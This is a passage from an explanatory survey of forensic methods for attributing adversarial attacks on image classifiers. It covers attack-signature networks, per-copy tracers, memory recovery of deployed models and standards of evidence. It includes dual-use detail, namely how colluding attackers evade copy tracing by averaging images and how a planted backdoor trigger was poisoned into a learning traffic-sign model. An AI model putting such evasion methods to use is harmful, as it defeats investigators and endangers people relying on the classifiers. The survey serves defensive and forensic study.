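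The network first estimates the clean image and subtracts this estimate from the image it received. The remainder, called a signature, approximates the alteration. A classifier then takes both the signature and the image as input.

The signature-based classifier identified the right attack for 80.1% of test images and the right attack family for 84.7%. Guessing among the 13 attacks would be right 7.7% of the time. An ordinary image classifier trained without signatures reached 73.2% for the attack and 84.2% for the family, so signatures help to distinguish individual attacks but barely help to identify the family.

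The 80.1% average overstates how well the network identifies adversarial attacks, because four of the 13 "attacks" are ordinary image damage (Gaussian noise, blur, salt-and-pepper noise and reduced contrast), which it recognized nearly every time. Each attack supplied the same number of test images, so accuracy on the other nine must have averaged only a little over 70%. Most of the confusion was between DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and NewtonFool, which all search for very small changes. Larger changes are easier to attribute. For FGSM, accuracy rose from 74.9% at a budget of 2 brightness levels to 94.5% at 16.

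The traces carry over fairly well from one victim to another. When trained only on images targeting ResNet50, the network was right for 75.4% of new images targeting that model and 69.8% of those targeting InceptionV3. A passive analyst might therefore get useful results without generating thousands of attacks on the victim.

An attack absent from training is a much bigger problem. The network can only output one of the 13 attacks it was trained on, so its answer will always be wrong. Ambati and colleagues also tested it on an easier task, identifying only the family of an attack left out of training. Accuracy was 57.2%, which is better than choosing among three families at random.

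Guo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, try to identify the attack, the victim model and the attack's strength together. Three attacks, five victim models and 20 strengths give 300 combinations. A network that treated each combination as a separate class identified the right one for only 61.2% of ImageNet images. Their multi-task network instead predicts the attack, victim and strength separately, using some shared layers. Strength means something different for each attack, so the network also uses its attack prediction to estimate strength.

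On ImageNet, this network correctly identified the attack for 99.8% of images and the victim model for 97.8%. For attacks with a pixel budget, its estimate of attack strength was typically off by about 7 brightness levels. When Guo and colleagues added clean images as a further class, to represent a detector's false alarms, accuracy was 99.8% for the attack and 96.4% for the victim model.

These results are much better than those of Ambati and colleagues, but the task was much easier. The only attacks were FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, which leave quite different patterns, and all three appeared in training. The FGSM and PGD budgets ran from 10 to 200 brightness levels, all above the usual 8. With a budget of 8, an error of 7 levels would make the strength estimate nearly useless.

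Identifying the victim model could still be useful. If the network outputs "VGG16" and the insurer has never used VGG16, the attacker may have prepared the photograph using a substitute model. But the network has classes for only five models, so it would attribute an image made with a privately trained substitute to one of those.

None of this identifies the person behind the attack. Guo and colleagues note that anyone can download attack tools and modify them. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) prove in *Identifying Adversary Characteristics from an Observed Attack* that an investigator can't identify the attacker from the attack without additional knowledge, because several possible attackers would have acted the same way.

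### Which copy did the attacker use?

A company that sells a classifier inside a car can't easily watch what buyers do with it. One buyer could test patterns against their own car's classifier until one makes it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, then put that pattern on a real stop sign to fool other cars. If every car has the same classifier, an investigator can't tell from the pattern whose car the attacker used.

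*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) describes a seller who gives each buyer a slightly different copy of a classifier. Buyers can query their copy and see its labels, but tamper-proof hardware keeps them from reading its weights. *Sitatapatra* (2019) had already noted that differences between models could expose the source of an attack, which cryptographers call traitor tracing. The tracing worked best on large, coarse alterations.

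Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, design the copies for this purpose. Each copy $M_i$ combines a shared classifier $C$ with its own small network, the tracer $T_i$:

$$M_i(x) = C(x) + \alpha\,T_i(x)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is small, at most 0.15 in the tracing tests, so the tracer rarely changes the label of a clean image. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 94.1%. But training makes the tracer's output change sharply in response to tiny changes in the image, so an attacker looking for a small change that flips the label tends to exploit the tracer rather than the classifier. All the tracers use the same trained network, but the seller assigns its outputs to the classes in a different order for each copy.

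To trace an image, the seller runs it through every copy. The class with the highest score is presumably the attacker's label, and the runner-up is presumably the original label. For each copy, the seller subtracts the tracer's output for the original label from its output for the attacker's label. The seller then suspects the copy with the largest difference. For an altered stop sign, copy A's tracer might output 0.6 for "speed limit" and −0.5 for "stop", a difference of 1.1. If the differences for copies B and C are 0.1 and −0.2, the seller suspects A.

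Fang and colleagues tested five copies against four attacks that use only labels. At the highest weight, they traced 90.2% to 98.0% of images to the right copy, depending on the attack, dataset and network, compared with 20% for guessing. They estimate that accuracy would stay above 96% with ten copies of the CIFAR-10 ResNet18. A car maker would need far more than ten copies. The basic scheme allows only 90 for a classifier with ten classes, though scrambling the tracers' inputs could provide more.

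These averages include images that fool only the copy they came from, which are trivial to trace and don't harm other buyers. For the HopSkipJump attack on CIFAR-10, only 108 of 1,000 images also fooled another copy, and tracing was right for 81 of those, or 75%. For another attack, QEBA, 342 images fooled another copy, and tracing was right for 94% of them. If one buyer's car misreads another buyer's sign, the investigator is dealing with an image that fooled another copy, so the 75% and 94% are more relevant than the 97.5% and 98.0% for all images.

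In *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023) watermark each copy of a classifier with a random mask. The copy sets the masked pixels to zero before it classifies an image. Changing those pixels can't affect the copy's label, so an attack on the copy tends to leave them unchanged. The seller retrains only the first layers for each copy and shares the rest, which reduces the training needed. The paper's demonstration code uses 50 copies and needs one adversarial image to trace an attack to a copy.

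*Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example* (Hu, Cheng and Dou, 2024) gives the calculation for cases where the seller also has the original image. Each copy gets an "innocence score", the average size of the change at the pixels that the copy masks. The copy with the lowest score is the suspect. Cheng and colleagues also have a version that works without the original.

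Hu and colleagues describe both tracing methods as reasonably accurate against a single attacker but ineffective against attackers who cooperate. A hypothetical four-pixel image shows why. Copy A masks pixels 1 and 3, copy B masks pixels 2 and 4, and copy C masks pixels 1 and 2.

| Source of the image | Change at each pixel | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on A | 0, 6, 1, 7 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
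| Attack on B | 5, 0, 8, 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average of the two | 2.5, 3, 4.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

The scores correctly identify A and B when their owners attack separately. If the two owners average their images, C gets the lowest score, even though its owner took no part in the attack.

Hu and colleagues respond by choosing the masks so that every group of customers, up to a fixed size, has a distinctive set of pixels that all its members mask. The investigator then scores groups instead of individuals, but has to know how many people took part. With 50 customers and three attackers, there are 19,600 groups to score. In the scheme of Fang and colleagues, an attack by two cooperating buyers reduced tracing accuracy from 98.0% to 50.0%. Training a different main classifier for each copy restored it to 97.5%, but removed the shared classifier that had made the copies easy to produce.

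Both methods require the seller to prepare the copies before the attack, as with the planted traces in the previous section, so the owner of a single fixed classifier can't use either method afterwards. An insurer with a website may not need them, because it can check its logs to see which account uploaded 300 nearly identical photographs.

The road sign is also harder to trace than the digital images in Fang and colleagues' experiments. Investigators would have to photograph the sign, and differences in angle, light and camera would disturb the pixel changes that tracing relies on.

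### Recovering the deployed model

All passive analysis of the victim's behaviour assumes that the analyst has the right copy of the victim. An insurer can archive each version of its classifier, but this may not be enough when a device keeps learning after it is sold. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Apple's Face ID, which takes new pictures for retraining when a user enters the correct PIN. Two phones that leave the factory with the same model can later have different ones, and the manufacturer's reference copy may match neither. A passive analyzer's result for an image could then depend on which copy the analyst used.

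A stored copy on the device may not help, since the manufacturer may have encrypted it. Oygenblik and colleagues instead recover the running model from a memory image, a snapshot of everything in the device's working memory. Their system, AiP, also needs a snapshot of the graphics card's memory, where the weights often are. There the weights are just long runs of numbers, with nothing to mark where one layer ends and the next begins. AiP proceeds in three steps:

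1. It searches the main memory for the object that represents the whole model, and reads the names and shapes of its layers.
2. It uses those names and shapes to find the matching records in main memory, which contain the address of each layer's weights. It discards records with invalid addresses or the wrong shape.
3. It builds an empty model with the same layers on the investigator's computer and fills in the recovered weights.

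Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on 30 combinations of model and software version in TensorFlow and PyTorch. AiP recovered every layer and weight, and each rebuilt model had the same test accuracy as the deployed one. Recovery took between 74 seconds and about six hours. The largest model had 94.6 million weights, which is small by current standards but enough for many image classifiers.

Another experiment shows that a reference copy only five minutes out of date can lead an investigator to find nothing wrong with a compromised model. The researchers took ten snapshots, five minutes apart, of a traffic-sign model that was still learning. From the fifth snapshot on, they added images with a planted trigger to its training data. Between one snapshot and the next, the share of triggered images that fooled the model rose from almost zero to 97.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed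 at about 95%.

After a crash, an investigator might see only that a car misread a marked sign. The cause could be a backdoor planted through training, as in this case, or an adversarial input prepared against a fixed model. Access to the weights can help distinguish the two. In a simulation by Oygenblik and colleagues, a test that used the recovered weights found the backdoor in every poisoned model, but also made four false findings about other classes. A test that could only query the models missed every backdoor and took roughly 30 to 40 times as long.

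To recover the model from memory, the investigator needs a complete snapshot, which secure hardware may prevent. A device that loses power or continues to learn after the incident may no longer hold the relevant model. AiP also relies on information about how the framework arranges its data, so an unfamiliar framework requires extra work.

### What an accusation would require

Schneider and Breitinger (2023), in *Towards AI forensics*, study systems that someone has deliberately built or altered to cause harm. They do not cover adversarial inputs, but their warnings apply here too. They distinguish between access to the suspect system and access to a similar one, and expect that the evidence will often be only circumstantial. They suggest asking how likely the suspect system was to behave as observed, compared with other systems.

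Such a comparison needs error rates for the particular question. If police find a Carlini-Wagner program on a suspect's laptop and the attribution network labels the adversarial image "Carlini-Wagner", the network's average accuracy of 80.1% doesn't measure the strength of that match. The investigator needs to know how often the network gives DeepFool images that label, and how many other people have the same program. Small samples also make the rates uncertain. The 75% tracing rate for HopSkipJump comes from 108 images, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 83%.

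The tests should also include sources that the analyst didn't expect. The rules of Fang and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues always pick the copy with the most extreme score, even if the image came from none of them. Suppose tracing is right 94% of the time when the source is one of the seller's copies, but half of all attacks come from substitutes. The suspected copy is then the source only 47% of the time. A tracer should be able to return "none of these", and its designers should measure how often it wrongly names a copy when the image was prepared elsewhere. The same applies to attributing the attack, where 57.2% accuracy on the families of unseen attacks is too low to support an accusation. The original flag may also be a false alarm because of the base-rate problem.

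Finally, another expert must be able to repeat the analysis. The owner should keep the file exactly as it arrived, because resizing or compressing it could erase the traces. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, lets others check that nobody has changed it. Along with the archived victim, the owner should keep the code that prepares images for it, the scores it gave, and the analyzer's version and threshold. For important decisions, the owner could also record the victim's internal computation. *NeuroTrace* finds this too slow for many live systems but suitable for audits and investigations after an incident.

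Even with a complete record, tracing identifies only a copy or an account, which someone may have stolen, shared or sold. In the insurance case, editing software with the 300 versions in its history would probably be stronger evidence against the customer than anything these methods could provide.
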